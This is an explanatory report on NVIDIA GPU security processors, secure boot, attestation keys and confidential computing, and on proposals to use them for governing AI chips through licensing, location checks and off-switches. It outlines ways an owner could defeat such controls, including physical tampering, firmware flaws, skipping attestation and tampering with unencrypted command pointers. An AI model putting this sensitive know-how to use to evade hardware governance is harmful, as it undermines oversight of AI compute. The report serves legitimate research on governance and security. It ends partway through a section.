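# Security processors on data-centre GPUs and their possible use for governing AI chips

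## What is a security processor, and what would it mean to govern a chip's use?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. GPUs began as hardware for drawing images, but data-centre versions now do most of the computation for training and running AI systems. Each of these chips has thousands of arithmetic units and at least one much smaller computer, called a security processor. The security processor runs only software that the manufacturer has approved and takes no part in the AI work. It controls how the chip starts and which settings people can change, and it protects the chip's secret keys.

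NVIDIA, the leading designer of these GPUs, added security processors for commercial reasons. The processors keep tampered software off the chip and let cloud customers process confidential data on machines they don't own. Some researchers and lawmakers have since proposed that a government, or several acting together, could use the same processors to learn where a chip is, measure how much work it does, or stop it from working unless it has permission.

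### Switching on a GPU

When an NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU is turned on, it can do nothing useful until it loads its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip and sets up its memory, clock speeds and connection to the rest of the server. Firmware usually sits in rewritable memory, which lets the manufacturer fix bugs after the sale but also gives an attacker somewhere to put their own program. The security processor therefore first has to verify that the firmware is genuine.

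It does so with a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short number that a fixed formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. NVIDIA signs the firmware's hash with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. The GPU computes the hash of the firmware it finds and checks NVIDIA's signature against it. If an attacker has altered even one byte, the check fails and the firmware does not run.

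Engineers call this secure boot. According to the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), it covers all the firmware on recent NVIDIA GPUs, and once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset. People who buy an H100 therefore cannot write their own firmware for it, which matters a good deal for governance because whoever holds the signing key decides what the chip runs at its lowest level.

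The public key and the first piece of code must be stored where nobody can rewrite them, since an attacker who could replace them could get any code approved. Manufacturers put them in read-only memory, which is part of the chip's circuitry, or in fuses, microscopic elements that the factory alters once to store a bit permanently. This starting point is called the root of trust. Trust in each later stage depends on the stage that checked it, but nothing checks the root itself, so everyone has to assume that it behaves correctly.

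Old firmware with a known bug still carries a valid signature, so an attacker could reload it to exploit the bug. Rollback protection prevents this by recording the lowest firmware version the chip will accept, which can be raised but never lowered. A chip can keep that record in fuses and burn another fuse after an important security update.

Suppose a hospital wants to rent this GPU to analyse patient records. It needs to know that it is connected to a real H100 with current firmware, not a program imitating one. The chip can supply an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the hashes of the firmware it loaded. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into the fuses of each H100 during manufacture and destroys all other copies. The chip uses this key to certify an attestation key,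 which it generates afresh at each full reset and uses to sign the statement. To prevent a dishonest operator from replaying an old statement, the hospital's software sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use, which the chip must include in what it signs.

Once the attestation is verified, the hospital can send its data into an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. An enclave is a protected area that runs code and keeps data out of reach of all other software on the machine, including the software the cloud company uses to run its servers. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the enclave from the server's main processor to the GPU, and data travel between the two only when encrypted.

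### Where the governance proposal came from

The idea of using security processors to govern AI chips grew out of trade policy. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. They proved difficult to enforce because neither the exporters nor the department could reliably tell who held a chip after it left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one smuggling case. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose one.

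With the October 2023 rules, the department also asked for proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large, potentially dangerous AI models. It suggested that chips with such features might become exempt from the controls.

Two reports took up the subject in January 2024. On 8 January, CNAS released *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It introduced the term "on-chip governance" and sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. Ten days later RAND, a US research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024). Its subtitle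 refers to exempting chips from particular export-control categories, so the paper reads as a fairly direct answer to the department's request. It worked out two mechanisms, a licence that runs out as the chip works and a limit on which chips may exchange data at high speed.

Both reports describe hardware and law as they stood at the start of 2024. Their lasting claim is that much of the necessary hardware already exists. CNAS argued that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA had many of the required features, and that moderate effort would probably close the functional gaps. But it estimated that making the features secure enough would take leading firms at least 18 months, and up to four years.

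### Five functions and what they need

Usage control is any function that serves a party other than the chip's owner by reporting, measuring or limiting how or where the chip is used. The proposals differ greatly in what they require of the hardware and are discussed below roughly in order of difficulty.

Proving identity is the least demanding function. The chip needs a secret key that its owner cannot read and a way to sign a fresh nonce with it, and somebody has to keep a register that links each chip's public key to an owner. The H100 already has the key. If an owner copied the key, any computer with the copy could impersonate the chip, and every other function that relies on the chip's signature would also fail.

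To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a nonce and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock, because the server does the timing, but it must answer quickly and the signing key must be inside it.

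Metering means counting the chip's work, perhaps in clock cycles, arithmetic operations or bytes moved to and from memory. GPUs already have performance counters that help programmers find out why their code is slow. But users can reset these counters, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A meter for governance must prevent users from resetting it, and must keep its count when the power goes off. Keeping the count is difficult because permanent memory is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, say once an hour, and fitting a small capacitor with enough charge to save the last value when the power fails.

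Licensing combines a meter with a brake. An authoriser, which could be a regulator, the manufacturer or a group of states, signs a licence that allows one particular chip a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance, and slows or stops when nothing is left. The authoriser can therefore slow or stop the chip by declining to issue the next licence. The hardware must hold the authoriser's public key where the owner cannot change it, remember which licences it has already used, and have a brake that the owner cannot disconnect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in RAND's version, a GPU without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences for certain processor features, is a commercial precedent. An Intel customer who cheated would gain little beyond those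 features, so the precedent shows that the mechanism can work but not that it can withstand a determined attack. Limits on how many chips may work together combine licensing with identity. Each chip checks who its neighbours are before exchanging data, and only the authoriser can raise the limit.

Checking the workload is the hardest of the five. A regulator might want to know whether a chip is training an AI model or simulating the weather, whether a forbidden dataset went into the training, or whether the developer ran a required safety test. The arithmetic units do this work, and little of it is visible to the security processor. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much access it would need. Performance counters might be enough to recognise AI training, or the monitor might need to read the application's memory, and more access creates more ways to leak trade secrets and more places to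 attack. A large training run also spreads over thousands of GPUs, so an accurate report from one of them describes only a small part of it. Ansari classes the use of enclaves for this purpose as still requiring research and development.

Licensing is the only one of the five that can constrain an owner by itself. The other four produce evidence, which an owner can decline to provide. CNAS therefore paired the two approaches, with verifiable reports for owners who cooperate and operating licences for those who refuse. Without the licence, someone outside the chip has to notice that evidence is missing and respond.

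### The owner as adversary

The existing hardware and the governance proposals are meant to defend against different adversaries. Confidential computing protects a tenant, such as the hospital, from the operator of the machine. The operator has physical access to the GPU, but the design assumes that nobody will cut into the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that NVIDIA's protections cover software attacks, attempts to return to old software and "basic physical attacks", such as placing a device on the connection between the GPU and the server to record the traffic. The protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service, in which the operator cuts off the power or the network.

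These assumptions are reasonable for a cloud business. The operator has paying customers and a reputation to lose, and would gain little from taking a GPU to a laboratory to steal one tenant's data. If the operator cuts the power, the tenant loses some time, but the data stay secret because the temporary keys that protect them are lost too.

Usage control has to restrain the chip's owner. The owner has the GPU in their own building for years, and perhaps thousands more of the same model. They can ruin a few while learning how the protection works, by opening the package and probing the circuits, or by disturbing the voltage just as the chip checks a signature. They may also have bought the chips for a purpose that the rules forbid. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has historically protected users from outsiders, whereas in governance the users themselves may be the attackers.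 A tenant who distrusts an attestation can take their data elsewhere, but a regulator has no such option because the owner already has the chip.

Denial of service also becomes an important problem, because an owner who wants to hide a chip's location can unplug the network cable. The obvious remedy is to make the chip stop when it has not received a fresh licence for some time, but then a network fault or a failure at the authoriser's end can also stop an honest owner's data centre.

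The early reports acknowledged this gap. CNAS warned that commercial versions of these features are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. RAND's paper, in a passage that Ansari quotes, found that the H100's protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

How much this matters depends on the chip's owner. CNAS distinguished three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues also adopt. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered. A company that would lose its supply of chips if inspectors caught it cheating probably belongs in one of the first two. For such owners, it may be enough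 to use a tamper-evident chip, on which physical interference leaves signs that an inspector can find. This does not help against a state that does not intend to let inspectors in.

Ansari argues that even for a state, opening and altering thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible. This holds for attacks that must be repeated on every chip, but much less for firmware flaws. If a laboratory found such a flaw by taking apart a single GPU, others could then exploit it on every GPU of that model through software alone. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a firmware off-switch on existing security hardware as the fastest kind to deploy, but warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure could defeat it, and proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into future chips instead.

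## Which security processors sit inside an NVIDIA data-centre GPU?

The three main candidates for running a firmware off-switch on an H100 are the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). Each is a microcontroller, a small but complete computer on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. Some boards also carry a separate chip that checks the GPU's firmware.

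The way work is divided among the security processors varies by GPU generation. The A100 (2020) belongs to the Ampere generation and the H100 (2022) to Hopper. Blackwell followed in 2024 and Rubin in 2026.

NVIDIA has published only outlines of what each processor does. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, the software on the server that operates the GPU, and compared the logs with NVIDIA's patents. They could therefore observe what passes between the server and the GPU, but mostly had to infer what happens inside the GPU. The other main source is the documentation for Nova, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs. Zhi Wang (2026), an NVIDIA engineer, wrote its description of FSP.

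### What each component does

On boards that have the separate chip, that chip starts first. It is a CEC1736, made by the American company Microchip, and NVIDIA calls it the external root of trust. According to Nertney's white paper, NVIDIA introduced this kind of external check with Ampere. The chip controls the flash memory that stores firmware while the power is off. In a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked why the company needs the chip when FSP can check firmware by itself. An NVIDIA engineer answered that the chip already controls every update to the flash memory, so it made sense to have it read and check the contents too. The chip can also send a signed report on itself and the memory's contents over a separate management connection.

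FSP is the root of trust inside the GPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts running from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the server's main processor. On a board with the external chip, both that chip and the code in FSP's read-only memory check FSP's firmware, so an owner who bypassed the external chip's check would still have to get past FSP's.

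GSP manages the GPU during normal operation. Its main program, the resource manager, sets up the hardware and allocates memory and other resources on instructions from the driver. Gu and colleagues found encodings for 1,588 types of command in NVIDIA's software development kit, so GSP's interface is much broader than FSP's. In confidential computing mode, GSP also establishes a shared secret with the driver, from which both derive the session's keys.

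SEC2 handles protected work from the server. It decrypts data, checks that nobody has tampered with commands on the way, and erases memory that a program no longer needs. Both the driver and ordinary GPU programs can send it work, whereas GSP communicates only with the driver. Gu and colleagues found that SEC2 on Hopper can decrypt but not encrypt, and NVIDIA has not explained why.

The copy engines, hardware blocks that move data between the server's memory and the GPU's, do most of the encryption of bulk data. They are not general-purpose processors and could not run a licence check. In the driver, an H100 has eight copy engines for secure transfers. Each has four keys, two for the driver and two for user programs, with one key in each pair for incoming data and the other for outgoing data. That makes 32 keys in all. The engines also change a counter with every message, so an attacker who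 records an encrypted message and resends it later gets an error.

### Starting a Hopper or Blackwell GPU

The GPU's processors start one another in a fixed order. The Linux kernel documentation and Gu and colleagues give broadly the same sequence for Hopper:

1. FSP starts from read-only memory, loads its own firmware and records in a register that it is ready. A register is a small storage location through which software controls or monitors hardware. The driver reads this one repeatedly until FSP has finished.
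2. The driver copies GSP's firmware from the server's disk into the server's memory. It then sends FSP a "chain of trust" message with the address of the first piece, its hash, a public key and a signature, and the location of GSP's start-up settings.
3. FSP copies that first piece of firmware and checks its signature. If the check succeeds, the firmware starts.
4. This firmware, which Gu and colleagues call the first mutable code, reserves some of the GPU's memory and copies the resource manager into it. It checks that the resource manager is genuine and then starts it on GSP.

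After that, the driver and GSP can set up their encrypted connection. The NVIDIA engineer on the forum added that GSP starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not observe this step because it takes place entirely inside the chip.

The driver supplies the public key in its message, so FSP must somehow check that the key is NVIDIA's. The kernel documentation does not explain how. Chip designers usually store a hash of the genuine key in read-only memory or fuses, and the chip compares it with a hash of the supplied key.

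GSP's firmware comes with the driver rather than from the flash memory on the board. NVIDIA can therefore change what GSP does through an ordinary driver update, which would make it easy to distribute a usage control. The firmware's signature prevents the owner from altering it, but the owner chooses which driver to install and can keep an older version. A control delivered this way would therefore depend on rollback protection or on some other reason for the owner to update.

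Every Hopper GPU has to go through this exchange with FSP at start-up, so NVIDIA could in principle add a check there by making FSP require a licence along with the firmware. The check would run only when the GPU starts or resets, however, so an owner could postpone the next one by leaving the machine on.

### How Ampere differed

On Ampere, SEC2 was near the beginning of the boot chain. *Hopper/Blackwell: add FSP Chain of Trust boot path* (Hubbard, 2026), a proposed change to Nova, says that Turing, Ampere and Ada GPUs start GSP through SEC2, while Hopper and Blackwell use FSP.

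The older sequence relies on Falcon, a microcontroller designed by NVIDIA. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* lists three security levels at which a Falcon can run. "Heavy secure" is the highest level. Code at this level can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware verifies its signature before it runs. "Light secure" code has fewer privileges, and non-secure code has the fewest. Heavy-secure code must load and check light-secure code.

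An Ampere GPU runs several such programs in turn. After a reset, one called FWSEC runs on GSP at the heavy-secure level. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, it checks firmware and loads it onto other microcontrollers, including the one that manages power. It also sets up a region of memory that ordinary software cannot overwrite. Code in SEC2's read-only memory then verifies a second heavy-secure program, the Booter, which checks the resource manager and starts it on GSP at the light-secure level.

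On Ampere, the driver has to manage most of these steps itself. It extracts programs from the firmware on the board, loads them onto the right processors and runs them in the right order. On Hopper, it waits for FSP and sends one message.

The evidence on Blackwell is slightly less clear. A later patch by Hubbard (2026) shows that Blackwell uses version 2 of the chain-of-trust exchange, where Hopper uses version 1, and according to the kernel documentation SEC2 has no part in either. But Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's own driver suggesting that GSP can also start through SEC2 on Blackwell. Both may be correct if Nova uses only one of two available routes. NVIDIA has moved these jobs between processors before and may do so again, so a governance scheme that specified "a check in FSP" could be out of date within a generation or two.

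### Changing settings without new firmware

FSP also has an interface called Product Reconfiguration Control (PRC), which lets software read and change the GPU's settings (NVIDIA calls them "knobs") without replacing any firmware. Examples in the kernel documentation are memory error correction, confidential computing mode, the configuration of NVLink (the fast connection between GPUs), and a mode for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and cloud companies typically run many on each server.

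Each knob has an identification number and two values. The active value applies until the GPU next starts. The persistent value sits in InfoROM, a small rewritable memory on the board, and takes effect at later starts. Nova uses the interface early in start-up to read knob 41, which determines whether the GPU should run in its shared mode. Nova's request contains a code for "read", the knob's number and a flag for the active or persistent value. FSP returns a status code and a 16-bit number.

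PRC is a configuration channel, not a licensing system. The documented PRC messages contain no equivalent of an authoriser's signature, an allowance or an expiry date. A persistent knob keeps its value until somebody changes it.

The more serious difficulty is that the server's operator can change the confidential-mode setting. NVIDIA allows this because cloud companies need to switch GPUs in and out of confidential mode as tenants come and go. A usage control needs a setting that the operator cannot change. PRC does show that NVIDIA can alter how a GPU behaves through a stored value, and the company could perhaps add a knob that accepts only values signed by an authoriser. It would still have to write the firmware that checks the signature, counts down the allowance and slows the chip.

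### The protected region and its firewalls

Confidential mode closes off most of the GPU's memory as a compute protected region. The arithmetic units work on unencrypted data inside this region at full speed and cannot read or write anywhere else. Hardware firewalls block access by the server and any other GPUs. Data leave the region only through hardware that encrypts them first, mainly the copy engines. A small part of the memory stays outside the region to hold encrypted data and commands in transit.

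*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, describes how a GPU enters confidential-computing mode. The operator writes the new mode to rewritable memory on the GPU board, either from the server's own software or through the small separate computer that technicians use for remote maintenance. The change takes effect only when the operator resets the GPU. The firmware then erases all memory and stored keys and sets up the firewalls before it opens the connection to the server. When the tenant's virtual machine shuts down, the GPU locks until the next reset, which erases everything again.

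A second firewall protects the GPU's registers. An administrator could use these registers to change the GPU's configuration and bypass the memory protection, so in confidential mode the hardware hides most of them from the server. NVIDIA has not published a list of the registers that remain visible.

Gu and colleagues read every register address they could reach on an H100. The server accesses the registers through a 16-megabyte window, and their program read this window four bytes at a time, making 4,194,304 reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error code. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code, and 1,042 reads, about one in 4,000, returned some other value.

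This is good evidence that the firewall works as NVIDIA describes, at least for reading. The scan does not show what the 1,042 remaining locations do, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain why each has to stay visible. A zero could mean either that the firewall is hiding a register or that there was never one at that address. The program did not try to write to any of the locations, and writing matters more to an attacker who wants to change a setting.

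An owner who never turns on confidential mode faces no register firewall and can read and change the GPU's memory from the server. A usage control that relied on confidential mode's protections would therefore need a way to make the mode compulsory. The mode would also complicate metering, because it disables the GPU's performance counters to prevent other users from inferring what a tenant is doing.

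### A mechanism first built for films

NVIDIA adapted the protected region from a feature for playing copyrighted video. Film studios want people to watch films on their computers without being able to copy them, so NVIDIA's GPUs decrypt the film into a closed-off area of memory called the video protected region. A secured display engine can read from this area and send the picture to the screen. If any other engine reads from it and then tries to write outside it, the hardware stops it with an error.

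When cloud companies became interested in confidential computing, a few NVIDIA engineers wondered whether a similar mechanism could hide a tenant's data. They found that Ampere GPUs already had enough of the hardware for a partial version. New firmware let them close off an area of memory for computation and allow only SEC2 to take data out, after encrypting it. NVIDIA called this Ampere Protected Memory, and Microsoft offered it to selected Azure customers in 2022, as Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud recount.

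The result kept data secret but not the tenant's program, and it could not prevent an attacker from altering either. NVIDIA needed new hardware to close those gaps, including the register firewall. The engineers asked for it late in the H100's development, and the hardware teams fitted it in. Hopper's copy engines also took over encrypting outgoing data, which SEC2 had done on Ampere.

This is probably the closest precedent for repurposing security processors to govern AI chips, and it is moderately encouraging. NVIDIA gave existing hardware a new function through firmware alone and had a fuller version ready one generation later. But the firmware version had serious gaps, and only NVIDIA could have made it, since nobody else can sign firmware for these GPUs. NVIDIA also expected the new function to increase GPU sales, an incentive that a licensing requirement would not provide.

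The video feature restrains the GPU's owner, as usage control would and confidential computing does not. The studio wants to stop someone who buys a graphics card and plays a film on it from copying that film. The stakes are much lower than for usage control, though, because a pirate who defeats the protection gets only a film, which hardly justifies the cost of a serious attack on the chip.

### Which processor sets the mode and signs the report?

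Public sources disagree about which processor puts a Hopper GPU into confidential mode and which one signs its attestation reports.

| Source | Sets confidential mode | Signs attestation reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's talk, as Gu and colleagues describe it | FSP | FSP |
| NVIDIA's patents, as Gu and colleagues interpret them | SEC2 | SEC2 |
| NVIDIA engineer on the developer forum | Not discussed | GSP |
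| Linux kernel documentation | FSP gives access to the setting | Not discussed |

Some of the disagreement between the kernel documentation and the patents may come from wording, because "setting the mode" could refer to either of two steps in one process. One is storing the operator's choice, which the kernel documentation says goes through FSP. The other is creating the protected region at the next start, which the patents assign to SEC2.

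The disagreement over which processor signs attestation reports is harder to reconcile. Gu and colleagues write, based on the patents, that only SEC2 can access the device identity key. But when they extracted the certificates from an H100, they matched the certificate for that key to the read-only start-up code in GSP. This is consistent with the engineer's forum answer, which says that a separate partition of GSP's firmware signs the reports. Patents often cover several possible designs, and a company need not build the one it describes. The certificates and the engineer's specific answer therefore make GSP the most likely signer on Hopper, though neither is conclusive.

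The sources establish that FSP starts first and checks GSP's first firmware, and that GSP runs the resource manager. Gu and colleagues measured the effect of the register firewall directly. The assignment of mode-setting and attestation to particular processors is inferred from patents, driver code and brief remarks by engineers.

Gu and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to a tenant which processor does the work, since the tenant has to trust all of them anyway. It may matter more for usage control. A function that signs a chip's location or checks its licence would need access to a key, and engineers would have to know which processor can use that key and how quickly it can respond. NVIDIA presumably has this information, but a regulator or an outside researcher would have to ask for it.

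### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, pairs Rubin GPUs with a main processor called Vera. The chips are in full production, according to NVIDIA's product page. The main system, the NVL72, puts 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors in a single rack. *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the whole rack as one trusted execution environment.

Vera Rubin considerably extends Hopper's design. When several Hopper GPUs work for one tenant in NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, they encrypt their traffic with the server but not the traffic among themselves, because encryption would slow it down. Vera Rubin encrypts both, as well as the direct links between GPUs and Vera processors. It also supports TDISP, an industry standard that lets a virtual machine check a device and then give that device access to the virtual machine's protected memory. On Hopper, data have to pass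 through a shared area outside that memory, with extra encryption in software.

Attestation likewise expands to cover the GPUs, main processors and network cards together. In the abstract of a talk on NVIDIA's attestation systems, Nertney and Gilson (2026) list remaining problems, including how to prove that separate components belong to the same machine. Without such proof, an attacker could relay a genuine answer from a chip somewhere else, or swap one component for another. A regulator who wants to know which chips are in a particular building would face the same problem.

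NVIDIA's account of Vera Rubin security covers the rack and the links between chips but does not explain how the Rubin GPU divides work among its internal processors. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026), a public page that tracks security certification, offers a small clue about Vera. It shows that a "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module" from NVIDIA entered the queue in August 2026 for review under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for hardware and software that performs encryption. The entry does not describe the module's function. The H100 has already passed at Level 2 of four, according to Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the certification. Level 2 requires physical tampering to leave visible evidence but does not require the module to resist it.

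The rack also has a possible control point outside the GPUs. BlueField-4, a separate processor for networking, storage and security, includes a system called ASTRA. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes ASTRA as a single point from which an operator can set up and isolate large AI systems. Like the knobs in FSP, it is a tool for the operator. Even if an authoriser could take it over, a control on BlueField-4 would restrict the rack and not the individual GPU, so it would no longer apply to a GPU that the owner moved to different equipment.

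## Where do the GPU's keys come from, and who controls them?

An H100 depends on four kinds of key, which differ in who creates them, how long they last and what their holder can do.

| Key | Who or what creates it | Where the secret part is | What ends its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | NVIDIA, during manufacture | Fuses in the GPU | NVIDIA revokes its certificate |
| Attestation key | The GPU, at start-up | Inside the GPU | New firmware produces a different key |
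| Session keys | The driver and the GPU, at the start of a confidential session | The tenant's virtual machine and the GPU | A reset |
| Firmware-signing key | NVIDIA | With NVIDIA | The chip stops accepting it |

Only the firmware-signing key determines how the chip behaves. The others identify the chip or protect data.

### The identity key and the attestation key

The device identity key in the GPU's fuses never changes, so its public half can serve as a serial number that is very hard to forge.

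If the GPU signed its attestation reports directly with this key, a bug that exposed the key would ruin the chip's identity for good. The GPU therefore signs them with a separate attestation key, which it works out at start-up. According to Gu and colleagues, once the GPU has checked its first piece of replaceable firmware, it mixes a secret from its fuses with measurements (hashes) of certain firmware. They do not give the formula, but designs of this kind generally use something like

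*K* = KDF(*s*, *h*)

where *s* is the fused secret, *h* is the hash of the firmware, and *K* is the number from which the chip makes the attestation key pair. KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way formula whose output looks random. If someone changes one byte of the measured firmware, *h* changes completely, and so does *K*. Nobody can compute the new key from the old one without knowing *s*. If *s* and *h* are the only inputs, the GPU gets the same key at every start until the firmware changes.

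Suppose an attacker uses a bug in one firmware version to read a GPU's attestation key. NVIDIA fixes the bug, and each GPU that installs the fix automatically gets a new attestation key. The GPU signs a certificate for the new key with its identity key, so it doesn't have to go back to the factory. The stolen key still works, but anyone checking the chip can refuse to accept keys from the flawed version.

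The certificate also records which firmware the key belongs to. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results of an attestation check, includes whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card works similarly and is better documented. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the card creates two certificates at start-up. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

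A regulator's register of chips would have to list identity keys, because attestation keys would go out of date whenever an owner updated the firmware that the GPU measures.

### From the chip to NVIDIA's root

A public key is a number, and no one can tell from it alone whether it belongs to an H100 or to a program on a laptop. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. Checking the certificate requires the signer's public key, which may need its own certificate, and so on up to a key that the person checking already trusts.

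Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the H100's chain:

1. The attestation certificate contains the public attestation key. The chip signs it with the device identity key.
2. The device identity certificate contains the public identity key. NVIDIA's provisioning authority, which certifies individual chips, signs it.
3. The provisioner certificate vouches for that authority.
4. The model certificate vouches for the provisioner certificate.
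5. The root certificate vouches for the model certificate. NVIDIA signs the root with its own key, since nothing stands above it.

The GPU supplies the first two certificates and the driver supplies the other three. The verifier, the software that checks an attestation for the tenant, replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. Otherwise a tampered driver could supply a false root with a complete false chain beneath it.

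The layers let NVIDIA keep the root key, its most valuable, away from the factories. For the trays that hold its network switches, NVIDIA keeps the root in a central service and the next certificate authority at its headquarters, and each factory has its own certificate authority that certifies devices. The GPU chain probably works the same way. If so, NVIDIA could revoke one factory's authority without replacing the root.

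NVIDIA runs the whole system. For the external root-of-trust chips in its networking equipment, it does not support attestation certificates from anyone else. A government could still keep its own register. Before export, a customs office could have each GPU prove its identity, record the GPU's public key, and sign its own certificate for that key, without changing the chip. But at that first check, the office would still depend on NVIDIA's certificate to know that the key was inside a real H100, so whoever controls NVIDIA's provisioning authority could certify an imitation.

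### Revoking a chip's certificate

NVIDIA may need to revoke a certificate early, for instance because someone has extracted a chip's private key. It runs an online service that lets verifiers check whether a certificate has been revoked, based on a web standard called the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes the service as checking device identity certificates in real time. The verifier sends the certificate's identifier, and can add a nonce so that nobody can replay an old answer. The service replies that the certificate is good, revoked or unknown.

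Revocation changes a record on NVIDIA's server but nothing in the chip. If the check finds a revoked certificate, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The user can ignore this advice, and a revoked H100 will still train models at full speed for an owner who doesn't need to prove the chip's identity to anyone.

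In confidential mode, the GPU will not run ordinary programs until software in the tenant's virtual machine marks it as ready, normally after a successful attestation. Because the tenant's software makes that decision, an owner who is also the tenant could presumably skip attestation.

NVIDIA's standard verifier also needs a network connection to reach the online service, but some of the most sensitive data centres have no internet connection. A governance scheme that relied on revocation would need another way to cover these sites, perhaps with signed lists of revoked chips that an inspector brings along.

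### Session keys

Certificates show the tenant which GPU is at the other end of the connection. To exchange data secretly, the tenant's virtual machine and the GPU also need keys that only they hold. They create these keys with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted connections.

The driver in the virtual machine opens the SPDM session, and GSP responds before its resource manager starts. In a typical SPDM key exchange, both sides start with a public point *G* on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but reversing the multiplication is impractical. The driver picks a secret random number *a* and sends *aG*. The GPU picks its own secret number *b* and sends *bG*. Each side multiplies what it received by its own number, so both arrive at *abG*. An eavesdropper who sees *aG* and *bG* has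 no practical way to compute *abG*. The GPU also signs its part of the exchange with a certified key, which prevents the machine's operator from posing as the GPU.

The driver and the GPU each compute the same master secret from this shared value, then use it to derive a separate key for each purpose. They normally derive each key by putting the master secret and a different label through a one-way function, so someone who learned one key could not work out the master secret or the other keys. Because each side does these calculations itself, the keys are never sent over the connection.

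Gu and colleagues list every key that an H100 derives:

| Component | What the keys protect | Calculation | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands, in two directions | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers, in two directions | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of two kinds of memory error | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work from user programs and from the driver | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| SEC2 | Instructions to erase memory | 2 × 1 | 2 |
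| Copy engines | Bulk data | 8 × 2 × 2 | 32 |
| Total | | | 44 |

The six GSP keys include only one for each kind of memory-error report because these reports travel only from the GPU to the driver. SEC2's six keys come in pairs, with one key to encrypt data and one to detect tampering. The encryption keys are used only for data that the virtual machine sends to SEC2, which fits the finding that SEC2 cannot encrypt.

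Even with 44 keys, some information is left unencrypted. Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands between the driver and GSP and found that the contents were encrypted but most of the accompanying information was not. The unencrypted information included the pointers that mark each side's place in the queue. An attacker who controls the server could change those pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands without being able to read them.

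The session keys last until the GPU resets, and the GPU does not allow a second session before then. Unloading the driver would destroy its copy of the keys, so NVIDIA tells customers to run a background program that keeps the driver loaded.

None of these keys gives the tenant any power over how the owner uses the chip. They protect one tenant's data for one session, and the owner can end that session at any time. Giving the session keys to a regulator would let it read the tenant's data but not limit the chip's work. An owner who never turns on confidential mode doesn't create session keys.

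### The keys that sign firmware

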